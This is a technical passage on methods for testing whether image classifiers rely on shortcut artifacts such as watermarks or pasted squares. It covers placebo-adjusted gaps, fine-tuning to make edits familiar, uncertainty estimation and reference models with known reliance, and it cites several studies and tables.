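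### Making edits familiar with random patches

A tester can train or fine-tune one model on pictures with random edits unrelated to either the artifact or the class, then run the test on that model. This is a middle course between testing the untouched model and training new models on pictures without the artifact. Fine-tuning briefly continues the training of an existing network, so it should keep more of the original's behaviour than training from scratch would.

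Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, retrain on edited images to evaluate heatmaps. They divide each picture into a grid and, in half of the training pictures, replace one randomly chosen patch with a fixed value. They leave the other half intact so that complete pictures stay within the training distribution. They fine-tune the network for 30 passes through the data, then delete each patch of a test picture in turn and record how far the score for the correct class drops. The test edits match the training edits exactly. Because the position of the missing patch is independent of the class, the masks carry no information about the class, so I(M; C) is zero.

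The table shows accuracy on complete pictures and after deleting the patches that lowered accuracy most.

| Network | Complete, before tuning | Complete, after | Patches deleted, before tuning | Patches deleted, after | Drop before | Drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% | 34.18 | 22.95 |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% | 35.20 | 25.76 |
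| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% | 23.51 | 18.19 |

Tuning removed about a third of the drop for the ResNet-50. It may have done so by making the network less sensitive to missing patches in general. But the network may also have learned to use more of the picture, so that it depends less on any one patch. The first effect would correct the test, while the second would change the reliance that the test is supposed to measure.

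Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning "could alter the model's behavior", but find that it does almost no harm to accuracy or to the learned features. Steady accuracy is weak evidence that fine-tuning left a model's reliance on shortcuts unchanged, since the two horse classifiers performed almost equally well even though only one relied on the tag.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, allow larger deletions. They fine-tune a network on pictures with up to a fraction β of the pixels deleted at random. In the test, they delete a random subset of the pixels that a heatmap ranks highly, but never more than β of the picture. If β = 0.1, for example, they delete at most 102 pixels from a 1,024-pixel picture, even if the heatmap marks half of it as important. This keeps the amount deleted within the range used in training, but the arrangement may still differ, because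 highly ranked pixels tend to lie together and the pixels deleted in training need not.

To check the method, they made heatmaps progressively worse by adding noise, so that they knew the correct order in advance. They then tested whether each benchmark recovered it when deleting important pixels first. In their scoring, −1 is a perfect result and +1 means that the order is exactly reversed. These are the results for Grad-CAM heatmaps of a ResNet:

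| Picture set | No tuning | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the heatmaps almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. F-Fidelity did best on both datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet the test without tuning was nearly as good, so the benefit of tuning seems to depend a good deal on the data. The check assumes that the heatmaps were good before the noise was added. The tuned network, which Zheng and colleagues call a surrogate, stands in for the original network.

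### Why the tuned model still differs

Random patches will sometimes cover the source tag. If pictures are divided into 16 patches and half of the pictures have one patch removed, any given patch is missing from about 3% of them. If the tag fits inside one patch, the classifier receives a few horse pictures without their tag and learns to classify them without it. Jain and colleagues removed half of the squares from each picture when they retrained their networks, so any small artifact would have been missing about half of the time. Heavier random editing during tuning makes the classifier more familiar with the edits, but it may also do more to weaken the shortcut under test.

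Keeping the random patches away from the tag can create a new cue. If the patches avoid the bottom left corner only in pictures with a tag, a patch in that corner becomes evidence against "horse". To prevent this, the patches would have to avoid the corner in every picture. The model would then have seen the fill only in other places, so a filled corner would still be unfamiliar when the tester removes the tag.

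Fine-tuning a model on pictures with meaningless pasted rectangles can also make insertion tests misleading, because the model may learn to ignore whatever lies inside a sharp rectangular border. A pasted tag would then have little effect, even though the model still relies on tags in the original photograph. Removing original tags as well as pasting new ones helps to detect this, because only the pasted tags have the border.

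A tester can find out some of what the tuning changed by running the test on several versions of the model:

- the deployed model, without any tuning
- a copy fine-tuned on random edits
- a copy fine-tuned for equally long on unedited pictures, which shows the effect of further training alone

Suppose covering the tag lowers the horse score by 0.35 in the deployed model, 0.34 in the copy tuned on unedited pictures and 0.30 in the copy tuned on random edits. If a box of the same size placed elsewhere barely changes that last copy's score, the 0.30 drop is probably not due to unfamiliarity with filled boxes. The deployed model probably relies on the tag too, since brief training on random patches is unlikely to have created that reliance.

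If the drop instead shrinks from 0.35 to 0.05, the deployed model may have reacted mostly to the filled box, or it may have relied on the tag and the tuning weakened that reliance. Running the same tuning on a reference model with a known shortcut would show how much the tuning weakens the model's reliance on it.

Tuning on edited images is less necessary for a vision transformer if the tester removes part of an image by dropping its tokens, since missing tokens seem to disturb the model very little. The tester can then examine the deployed model itself.

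Developers can also avoid the difference between the tuned and the deployed model by including random edits in the training data from the start. Wei and colleagues describe an approach of this kind by Turbé and colleagues (2023), who added corrupted examples to the original training data for classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. Testers then examine the same model that people use, and that model has already been trained on edited inputs. Because the edits must be part of the original training, this approach does not help with a classifier that is already in use.

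## Computing the gap that remains after the placebo

The placebo-adjusted gap subtracts the effect of the placebo edit from the effect of the artifact edit. With x for the original image, x_A and x_P for the two edited images and s for the class score, it is

D = [s(x_A) − s(x)] − [s(x_P) − s(x)] = s(x_A) − s(x_P).

The original image's score cancels, so the adjusted gap compares two edited images, and a tester could compute it without running the classifier on the original. The original's score is still useful for measuring the placebo gap, s(x_P) − s(x). Suppose the adjusted gap is 0.10. If the placebo gap is 0.01, a slight mismatch between the placebo and the real edit can't explain much of the adjusted gap, but if the placebo gap is 0.40, a mismatch of a quarter could explain all of it.

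Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use a gap of this form for models that answer yes/no questions about pictures. In one test, they measure the model's error rate with a pasted-in sentence that denies an object is present, then subtract its error rate with a sentence that correctly confirms the object. Both pictures contain lettering, but the confirming sentence is not neutral because it may help the model. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time with a neutral sentence, 35% with the denial and 10% with the confirmation. The gap is 25 points, but the denial raised the error rate by only 15.

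The original image's score cancels out only if the changes in score keep their signs. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measures each edit's effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities, which can't be negative. By this measure, removing an object shifted the answers by 0.061 more than the sham edit did, with a 95% interval from 0.042 to 0.081. A difference between two such distances can miss an effect. If the artifact raises a score by 0.10 and the placebo lowers it by 0.10, the difference between the distances is zero, although the two edited images' scores differ by 0.20.

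### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction assumes that the nuisance effects are equal in both edits and that they add to the artifact's effect without changing it. If they are equal, D measures the effect of the artifact's content in an edited picture. Concluding that the content has the same effect in an untouched photograph also requires additivity.

Drug trials depend on the same assumptions. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives* explains that researchers can isolate the effect of a cough medicine only if the placebo response is exactly the same in both arms. In an image test, the nuisance effects differ if the placebo patch is stranger than the artifact or covers something else.

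They can also be unequal because of how the tester selected the images. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) searches for unknown shortcuts by comparing pictures that a model gets wrong or barely right with those it classifies most confidently. Any large edit tends to move such extreme scores. Slight blur or a small change in brightness moves them much less, so it is too weak a control for a new background. Alavi therefore uses a placebo made by the same operation, such as another background of the same type.

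*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) tested additivity directly. The researchers injected a strong salt solution into the jaw muscles of healthy volunteers, 46 of whom completed the study. Each volunteer had four injections, with or without the painkiller lidocaine, and with or without being told that the injection contained a painkiller. The researchers measured pain as the area under the curve of its intensity over time.

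Hidden lidocaine reduced this area by about 4,650 mm², and a placebo that volunteers believed to be a painkiller reduced it by 1,626. These reductions add up to 6,279, but lidocaine that volunteers knew about reduced the area by only 5,455. In an ordinary trial, subtracting the placebo effect from 5,455 would give about 3,830, which is 18% less than the effect of the hidden drug.

The evidence for this shortfall is fairly weak (P = 0.049), and the difference in peak pain was not significant. The shortfall was larger in volunteers with large placebo effects. Lund and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern is automatic, because the placebo effect is used to calculate the shortfall.

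A similar experiment with images would need a real sticker. The tester could photograph an object with and without it, then paste an image of the sticker into one copy of the sticker-free photograph and a placebo into another. If the real sticker changes the score by more than D, the subtraction underestimates the sticker's effect in ordinary photographs.

Additivity can also fail because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose an artifact always adds 1 to the log-odds of a class that starts at a probability of 0.20. If the edit alone has no effect, the artifact raises the probability to 0.40, so D is 0.20. If the edit alone adds 4 to the log-odds, the placebo raises the probability to 0.93, and adding the artifact raises it to 0.97. D is then 0.04, although the model gives the artifact the same weight in both cases.

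### An invented example with skin lesions

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester suspects that a classifier treats a coloured patch beside a skin lesion as evidence that the lesion is benign. The tester takes 500 pictures of malignant lesions without patches and pastes a coloured patch into each. For the placebo, the tester pastes a grey patch of the same size in the same place. The table shows the mean probability of "benign" and the log-odds of that mean.

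| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Grey patch | 0.33 | −0.71 |
| Coloured patch | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Raw gap | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| Placebo gap | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted gap | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted gap as a share of the raw gap | 50% | 45% |

A grey patch causes half of the 0.26 rise. Without the placebo, the tester would have attributed the whole rise to the coloured patch.

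To find the uncertainty, the tester subtracts the grey-patch score from the coloured-patch score for each lesion. This pairing removes the variation that comes from some lesions looking more benign than others. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of their mean is 0.30 / √500, or about 0.013. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean difference of 0.13, or about 0.10 to 0.16.

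This interval is for the mean difference and is a poor guide to the difference for a single lesion. If the differences follow a bell curve, the coloured patch gives a lower "benign" score than the grey patch for about a third of the lesions.

The adjusted share is smaller in log-odds than in probability because the same rise in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1. The grey patch accounts for the rise from 0.20 to 0.33, which leaves only the rise from 0.33 to 0.46 to attribute to the coloured patch.

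The log-odds column treats all 500 images as if they had the mean probability. In a real test, the tester should convert each image's score to log-odds before averaging, which can give a very different result. For example, two images with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.39 have a mean probability of 0.20, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, but the mean of their separate log-odds is −2.52.

### Probability, log-odds or changed labels

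Probabilities are easier to interpret, but there is a theoretical argument for using log-odds. Alavi analyses a simplified linear model in which, once the class is known, the artifacts are independent of the object and of each other. Each artifact then shifts the log-odds up or down by a fixed amount, log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training pictures in which the artifact agrees with the class. An artifact that agrees 95% of the time shifts them by about 2.9, whatever else the picture contains. Additivity in log-odds is a reasonable starting assumption, but it may not hold for deep networks, which can combine evidence in more complicated ways.

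Log-odds can give a lot of weight to tiny changes in probability. Suppose the artifact raises one image's score from 0.50 under the placebo to 0.60, and lowers another's from 0.05 to 0.01. The mean adjusted gap is +0.03 in probability but −0.62 in log-odds. The signs differ because the log-odds average depends mostly on the second image. A tester who gets such a result should examine the individual images before drawing a conclusion from either average.

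Economists have studied a closely related problem. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group, assuming that both would have changed equally without the policy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that if this assumption holds for wages in dollars, it will generally not hold for the logarithm of wages. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) worked out when it holds on every scale that keeps values in the same order. Essentially, some people must be as good as randomly assigned to the policy, and the distribution of outcomes without the policy must be stable over time for everyone else. Either group may make up the whole population.

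Image tests have an advantage here because every image receives both edits, so the two sets of scores start out identical. If the placebo also reproduces the full distribution of scores that the artifact edit would give without the artifact's meaning, a meaningless artifact has an average adjusted gap of zero on every scale. But a placebo may match only the average probability, in which case a gap can appear in log-odds even for a meaningless artifact. Reporting the gap on both scales helps reveal this problem, although a real effect will also differ in size between them.

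Counting changed labels shows how often an artifact would alter the classifier's decision, which may be what its users care about most. But the count misses every change in the classifier's output that doesn't cross the decision boundary. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* found that its score based on changed answers was often near the maximum, because examples where the answer stays the same can't count as failures.

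Counting changed labels can also miss two shortcuts when each compensates for the other. Suppose the object contributes 3 to a linear model's score and two artifacts contribute 2 each, for a total of 7, and the answer is right whenever the score is above zero. Reversing either artifact lowers the score by 4, to 3, and the answer stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −1 and changes the answer. A tester who checked the artifacts one at a time would count no changed labels and might conclude that the model relies on neither. Alavi describes this failure in theory and observed it in networks trained on pictures with four artificial shortcuts.

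### Uncertainty from the images and from the placebo

The interval of 0.10 to 0.16 accounts only for the choice of lesions. Many testers calculate such intervals with a bootstrap, which doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. They draw 500 images from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recompute the adjusted gap. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Both edited versions of an image must stay together in each draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

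Choosing placebo patches or positions at random adds uncertainty. If each image has its own random placebos, the tester can resample each image together with its placebos. Mohammad and Younis, for example, drew two placebos per image to check their object removals. The placebos moved two models' answers by 0.32 to 0.41 in log-odds, while erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8.

If the tester instead uses the same few patches on every image, the scores form a table with a row for each image and a column for each patch. One unusual patch then affects a whole column, so resampling only the images makes the interval too narrow. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) proposes resampling the rows and columns separately. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), no exact bootstrap exists for tables of this kind, but this method usually overestimates the variance only slightly.

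In the skin example, suppose the tester replaces the grey patch with five natural patches. The average adjusted gap is still 0.13, but the gaps for the five patches have a standard deviation of 0.04. This adds a standard error of 0.04 / √5, or about 0.018. Combining it with the standard error of 0.013 from the images gives a total of about 0.022, which widens the 95% interval to roughly 0.09 to 0.17. Testing thousands more lesions would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty now comes from having only five patches. Five is also too few for a reliable bootstrap over patches, so the tester should use more if possible.

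The tester should report the adjusted gap for each kind of placebo separately instead of averaging the placebos together. In the street-scene experiment by Rosenzweig and colleagues, the shortcut patches succeeded at an average of 20.6 positions. Subtracting each placebo's figure leaves a gap of 15.3 for shuffled patches, 12.6 for mean-colour patches and 8.7 for random natural patches. All three gaps are positive, but the largest is almost twice the smallest.

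A report should give this range and name the strictest placebo that still lacks the suspected cue. The tester should choose that placebo before running the test.

### Allowing for a model's general fragility

Adjusted gaps are harder to compare between models, because some models react strongly to any edit and others hardly react at all. A 10-point gap may be close to the maximum for one model but a small fraction of the maximum for another.

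Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, correct for this with a measure called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). They collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of every object. They then added random noise either to the object or to the background and measured each model's accuracy. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two,

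RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more. The denominator is the largest difference possible for a model with that mean accuracy. If ā is 0.30, the largest difference is 0.60, or 2ā, which occurs when one accuracy is 0 and the other is 0.60. If ā is 0.90, the largest difference is 0.20, or 2(1 − ā), which occurs when one accuracy is 1 and the other is 0.80. RFS therefore lies between −1 and 1.

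For example, a model with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85 has a difference of 0.10 out of a possible 0.20, so its RFS is 0.50. A model with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.50 has the same difference, but out of a possible 0.90, so its RFS is only 0.11.

Moayeri and colleagues found the lowest RFS in ResNets with adversarial training, which uses training pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. Standard ResNets had a much higher RFS. This was somewhat surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds with being easier to fool. The trends were nearly identical when the researchers equalised the total noise across regions, so the result did not depend on larger regions receiving more of it. But a low RFS doesn't prove that a network uses the background as evidence for the class, because background noise is also an unfamiliar edit that these networks may tolerate less well.

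An adjusted gap can use the same denominator, with the scores under the artifact and the placebo replacing the two accuracies. In the skin example, the mean probabilities give 0.13 / (2 × 0.395), or about 0.16. Dividing by the placebo gap instead would make the ratio enormous when the placebo has almost no effect.

Normalising also magnifies small differences near the ends of the scale. If a model classifies 99.5% of 1,000 pictures correctly with one edit and 98.5% with the other, its normalised gap is 0.50, although the two results differ by only ten pictures. The tester should therefore report the gap both before and after normalising, with an interval for each.

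### When the gap has the opposite sign

In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025), ignoring the sign would reverse the conclusion. Continual learning means training a network on one task after another while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. Gu and Shi studied whether earlier training makes a network more likely to adopt a shortcut in a later task. Their Einstellung Rigidity Index, named after people's tendency to stick with a familiar solution, combines learning speed, final accuracy and reliance on a suspected artifact.

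They trained ResNet-18 networks on eight groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, and then on four new groups. Every picture in two of the new groups had a magenta square in its top left corner. For the test, the researchers compared accuracy on these pictures with accuracy after they had covered the magenta square with a black one. For a model M, the difference is

Δ_M = accuracy with magenta − accuracy with black.

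This gap is already adjusted for the placebo, the black square. Gu and Shi then subtracted the gap of a network trained from scratch on the four new groups alone. They call the result relative suboptimal feature reliance, SFR_rel = Δ_CL − Δ_S, where CL stands for the continual learner and S for the network trained from scratch. They also propose a version that ignores the signs of the gaps, CSR_rel = |Δ_CL| − |Δ_S|. The table gives the average accuracies, and its last three columns are calculated from them.

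| Training method | Magenta | Black | Δ | SFR_rel | CSR_rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.628 | 0.608 | +0.020 | – | – |
| DER++ | 0.601 | 0.676 | −0.075 | −0.095 | 0.055 |
| EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | −0.085 | −0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPM | 0.602 | 0.694 | −0.092 | −0.112 | 0.072 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | −0.095 | −0.115 | 0.075 |
| DGR | 0.381 | 0.502 | −0.121 | −0.141 | 0.101 |

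All five continual learners did worse with the magenta square than with the black one. The paper says at one point that this was true of every model, but the network trained from scratch did better with magenta by 0.020. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the black square, which was 0.033.

Every continual learner has a negative gap, so ranking them by SFR_rel shows only how much the magenta square hurt each one, not how much each relied on it as a shortcut. DER++ ranks first because the square hurt it least, and DGR ranks last. CSR_rel exactly reverses the order, putting DGR first as the method most sensitive to the square. Gu and Shi conclude that the square distracted the continual learners and did not serve them as a shortcut.

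The square may have been of so little use partly because both groups had the same one, so it could separate them from the other two new groups but not from each other. The paper gives chance accuracy as 0.5, which suggests that the test was mainly about telling these two groups apart.

A tester should therefore state in advance which class the artifact is expected to favour, and report the signed gap for each model before comparing models. A gap in the opposite direction is evidence against the suspected shortcut, although the artifact could still be a shortcut for another class. In this experiment, the negative gaps could mean that the magenta square lowered accuracy or that the black square raised it. Measuring accuracy on the same pictures with neither square would help show which.

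## Checking the test on models whose reliance is known

Nobody knows in advance how much a deployed classifier relies on an artifact, so a tester who finds an adjusted gap of 0.13 has no correct answer to compare it with. To get one, the tester trains reference models on pictures in which the link between the artifact and the class is known, then runs the same test on them with the same placebo.

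### A model to flag and a model to clear

The check needs at least two reference models with the same architecture, pictures and training method. For the tied model, the tester adds the artifact mostly to training pictures of one class. The artifact then helps predict the class, so the test should flag this model. For the balanced model, the tester adds the artifact equally often to every class. The test should clear this model because the artifact, though present in training, doesn't help predict the class.

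Clark and colleagues trained both kinds. In their cat and dog experiment, the tied networks were trained on pictures with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and the balanced networks on pictures with the watermark on half of each. There were as many cats as dogs, so half of the training pictures had the watermark in both cases, and only its link with the animal differed. The table gives the AUROC for these networks and for the networks trained without watermarks, averaged over 25 runs, on three sets of test pictures.

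| Training pictures | Test: watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: on half of each | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The balanced networks score almost the same on all three sets, as they should if they don't treat the watermark as evidence. The tied networks do worst when half of each animal's pictures have the watermark. AUROC depends only on how the pictures rank against each other, and in that set some cats get a push towards "dog" while some dogs don't. With no watermarks, no picture gets that push, so the ranking changes less.

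The networks trained without watermarks are a weaker control because they differ from the tied networks in two ways. They had no link to learn, and their training pictures never included the watermark. Adding it to half of each animal's pictures lowers the AUROC by 0.073 for the tied networks, 0.027 for those trained without watermarks and 0.007 for the balanced ones. A tester would therefore attribute more than a third of the tied networks' drop to edit sensitivity if the baseline were the networks trained without watermarks, but less than a tenth if it were the balanced networks. The lower share is probably more accurate, since the tied networks were trained on pictures with the watermark.

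A model trained without the artifact can also make a bad test look good. A test that only detects whether the artifact was in the training data would correctly flag the tied model and clear the model trained without the artifact. But it would also flag the balanced model, which would expose the mistake.

Heatmaps do badly in this check. Whether a network was tied or balanced explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps marked the watermark. All five heatmap methods marked it most strongly in the networks trained without it.

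Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with brightness, an artifact that has no border. They trained some networks on darkened animals and brightened vehicles, and balanced networks on pictures darkened and brightened equally often in each class. The balanced networks again scored almost the same on every test set (0.891 to 0.896). Networks trained on pictures of normal brightness dropped from 0.898 to about 0.876 when the test pictures varied in brightness.

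Testing the balanced model also shows how well the placebo matches the artifact. The adjusted gap is roughly M + (E_A − E_P), where M is the effect of shortcut reliance and E_A − E_P is the mismatch between the two edits. M should be close to zero for a balanced model, so its adjusted gap estimates the mismatch. If the adjusted gap is 0.13 for the deployed model and 0.03 for the balanced model, shortcut reliance accounts for about 0.10. This assumes that, apart from shortcut reliance, both models react to the edits in the same way.

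That assumption can fail if the balanced model was trained on pasted artifacts, because its training images then contained seams from the pasting, while a deployed model trained on untouched photographs has had no exposure to seams. The test may find no reliance in the balanced model but mistake the deployed model's reaction to seams for reliance on the artifact. To avoid this, the tester can balance real photographs by leaving some out. If 200 of 1,000 horse photographs have a source tag and 2% of the other photographs do, keeping only 16 of the tagged horse photographs makes the shares about equal, but the model then trains on far fewer tags. Another option is to paste the training artifacts with one method and the test artifacts with another.

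### Aligned and reversed test sets

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) planted shortcuts in chest X-rays by giving each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart, its own symbol. They marked 90% of the training X-rays. Nine out of ten marked X-rays got the symbols of the findings that were present, and the rest got the symbols of the findings that were absent. As a result, each symbol appeared on 81% of the X-rays with its finding and 9% of those without it.

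They tested the networks on 234 X-rays that three radiologists had labelled by consensus. The symbol was on every X-ray with the finding in the aligned version, and on every X-ray without the finding in the reversed version. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five findings. The last network first learned to match X-rays with the text of their reports, a method called CLIP.

| Network | Original | Aligned | Reversed |
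|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| ResNet-50, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, fine-tuned on clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP with symbols, fine-tuned on clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUROC of 0.001 means that the network ranked almost every healthy X-ray above almost every diseased one. The score rose to the maximum on the aligned set and fell to almost zero on the reversed set. If the symbols had merely disturbed the network, both scores should have fallen. Symbols that happened to resemble disease could produce a milder version of this pattern, but then the network trained without symbols should have shown it too.

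That network hardly reacted to the symbols, unlike the networks that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks, possibly because many X-rays already have letters and markers on them, so another symbol is less unusual there than on a photograph of a cat. A model trained without the artifact may therefore be an adequate control for some kinds of picture, but a tester can't assume so in advance.

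### Raising the share of pictures with the artifact

Comparing a model that relies strongly on the shortcut with one that doesn't rely on it shows whether a test can distinguish the two. Adding models trained with progressively stronger links between the shortcut and the label shows whether the test also responds to intermediate differences in reliance.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained such a series on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. They pasted a coloured square into the lower right corner of a share of the dog pictures, and trained a new small network for each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks correctly classified fewer ships with the same square pasted on. They also recognised fewer dogs without the square, though this drop became large only at extreme shares.

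The difference between ships and dogs makes sense if the networks use both the presence and the absence of the square as evidence. Only dogs had the square, so its presence pointed to "dog" even when few dogs had it. Its absence was weak evidence against "dog" for most of the series. If a is the share of dogs with the square and no other picture has it, a missing square changes the log-odds of "dog" by log(1 − a), which is −0.69 when half of the dogs have squares and −3.0 when 95% do.

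The study describes no placebo square, but the direction of the trend partly makes up for this. Accuracy on ships with squares fell along the series. If the networks had only been reacting to something unfamiliar, it should have risen, because networks later in the series had seen more squares.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) checked a removal test that covers a named feature, such as glasses, and measures how far the prediction drops. To check it, they trained classifiers at 11 shortcut rates from 0% to 100%. The rate was the share of each class's training pictures that had a solid block pasted in. The block was equally common in every class but had a different colour for each, so only its colour indicated the class. At 0%, each classifier was about as accurate on pictures without blocks as on pictures like those in its training. Classifiers trained at higher rates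 did progressively worse on the pictures without blocks.

A classifier that relies more on the blocks should rely less on everything else, so covering real features should matter less. The average effect of covering 26 features of celebrity faces, or 103 features of everyday scenes, shrank along with the accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. TCAV, an older method for finding features as directions inside the network, had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42. The paper describes the accuracy measure used in these correlations as accuracy on clean pictures in one place and as the accuracy gap in another.

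The classifiers at the top of the series are hard to interpret. At a rate of 100%, every training picture had a block, so a picture without one is off-distribution. Poor accuracy on such pictures may come from the missing cue or from the unfamiliar empty corner. A balanced classifier trained with randomly coloured blocks on every picture would show how much the empty corner contributes. Tokas and colleagues also report no results for covering random regions of the same size. Their correlation over 11 classifiers shows that the effect of covering the features shrinks, but the effect of covering any region may shrink too, perhaps because the scores were already low before anything was covered.

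### What a dose-response check should show

The tester measures the adjusted gap and the placebo gap on every model in the series. The adjusted gap should rise with the strength of the planted link, while the placebo gap should stay flat, because the models had nothing to learn about the placebo in training. Medical researchers use similar reasoning when they have more confidence in a treatment effect that grows with the dose.

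For an ideal classifier, the tester can calculate the expected rise. As with the tags pasted into training pictures, the artifact's presence changes the log-odds by log(a / b), where a and b are its shares in the favoured class and the other class. Its absence changes them by log((1 − a) / (1 − b)). An insertion test moves the picture from absence to presence, so the change is

log(a / b) − log((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

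| Share in the favoured class | Share in the other class | Expected change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.69 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.77 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.39 |

A series like this is better than one that starts without the artifact. If the classes are the same size, half of all pictures contain the artifact at every step, so the models are equally familiar with it. The model at 50% is also the balanced reference model. Real networks won't match these numbers exactly, but their gaps should follow the same order.

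When scores are probabilities, the curve flattens near the top even if the test works perfectly. If a picture's score starts at 0.20, adding 2.77 to its log-odds raises the score by 0.60, while adding 4.39 raises it by only 0.75. Individual networks also differ by chance, so the tester needs several at each step.

If the placebo gap rises with the dose, the placebo is probably too similar to the artifact. For example, a model trained with a yellow square in one corner may treat any square there as weaker evidence for the same class. If the adjusted gap is just as large at a dose of 50% as at 90%, the test is measuring something other than the link between the artifact and the class.

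Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, avoid needing a separate placebo by reassigning the artifact. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut agreed with the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. They used two test sets, one with the same agreement as the training pictures and one with randomly assigned shortcuts. With higher training agreement, accuracy rose on the first set and fell on the second, most strongly for squares and colour casts. Both sets contain the same kinds of square, so a general reaction to squares can't explain why the scores diverged.

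### Why a planted artifact may flatter the test

A planted artifact is usually easier to detect than a natural one, partly because its link to the label is stronger. By the formula above, adding a symbol in the X-ray study should multiply the odds of a finding by about 43. A tag on 20% of horse pictures and 2% of others should multiply the odds of "horse" by about 12. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their links were probably stronger than those in a typical dataset.

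Networks may also learn a bold mark more readily than a subtle one. Dembinsky and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on pictures that showed only the clothes or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a coloured square, the network did better on the shortcut alone than on the clothes alone, even at 50% agreement. When it was a background or colour cast, the network relied mostly on the clothes at that level. A test that succeeds with squares may therefore miss weaker reliance on a background.

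The edit is also unusually accurate. If software pastes the same square into the training and test pictures, the test reproduces the cue exactly, including its seams. A tester who inserts a natural artifact, such as a ruler beside a mole, has to copy it from another photograph with different light and sharpness. The classifier may respond less to this copy than to a real ruler, and it did not see the copy's seams in training.

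Bold marks can also make heatmaps look more accurate than they are because of their pixel values. Clark and colleagues repeated their watermark experiment with inverted colour codes, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate. But for the tied networks, three of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less weight than the same area without it. Part of the methods' earlier success had therefore come from the watermark's high pixel values. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which planted features blend into the picture.

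A tester can make the check harder by planting copies of the suspected artifact at its natural contrast and by including models trained on data where the artifact is only weakly correlated with the label. The weakest correlation that the test reliably detects is its detection limit. Suppose the test flags models trained with the artifact in 80% of one class and 20% of the other, but misses those trained with 60% and 40%. A negative result on the deployed model then rules out only fairly strong reliance.

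### Comparing a model before and after a correction

Developers who find a shortcut often retrain the model to remove it, then repeat the test. A smaller gap may mean that the model relies less on the artifact, or that retraining made it more tolerant of the edit.

*On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) describes two classifiers of cats and trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointy ears, while the other uses the whole animal. Covering the ears with a rectangle should make only the first misclassify cats. But if the rectangle's straight edges look like part of a truck, both classifiers predict "truck". Accuracy then falls equally for both, although only the first relies on the ears.

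To detect such effects, the researchers count how much more often a network wrongly predicts each class after an edit. They train five networks of each kind and find the class with the largest average increase. Their data interference index multiplies that class's average share of all the increases by the average size of its increase. The index is high if an edit consistently shifts the networks' predictions towards one class. When CIFAR-10 pictures were cut into squares and the squares shuffled, the wrong predictions of networks with ordinary training shifted towards "truck". After the researchers removed trucks from the data and retrained, the networks' wrong predictions on covered pictures shifted towards boats.

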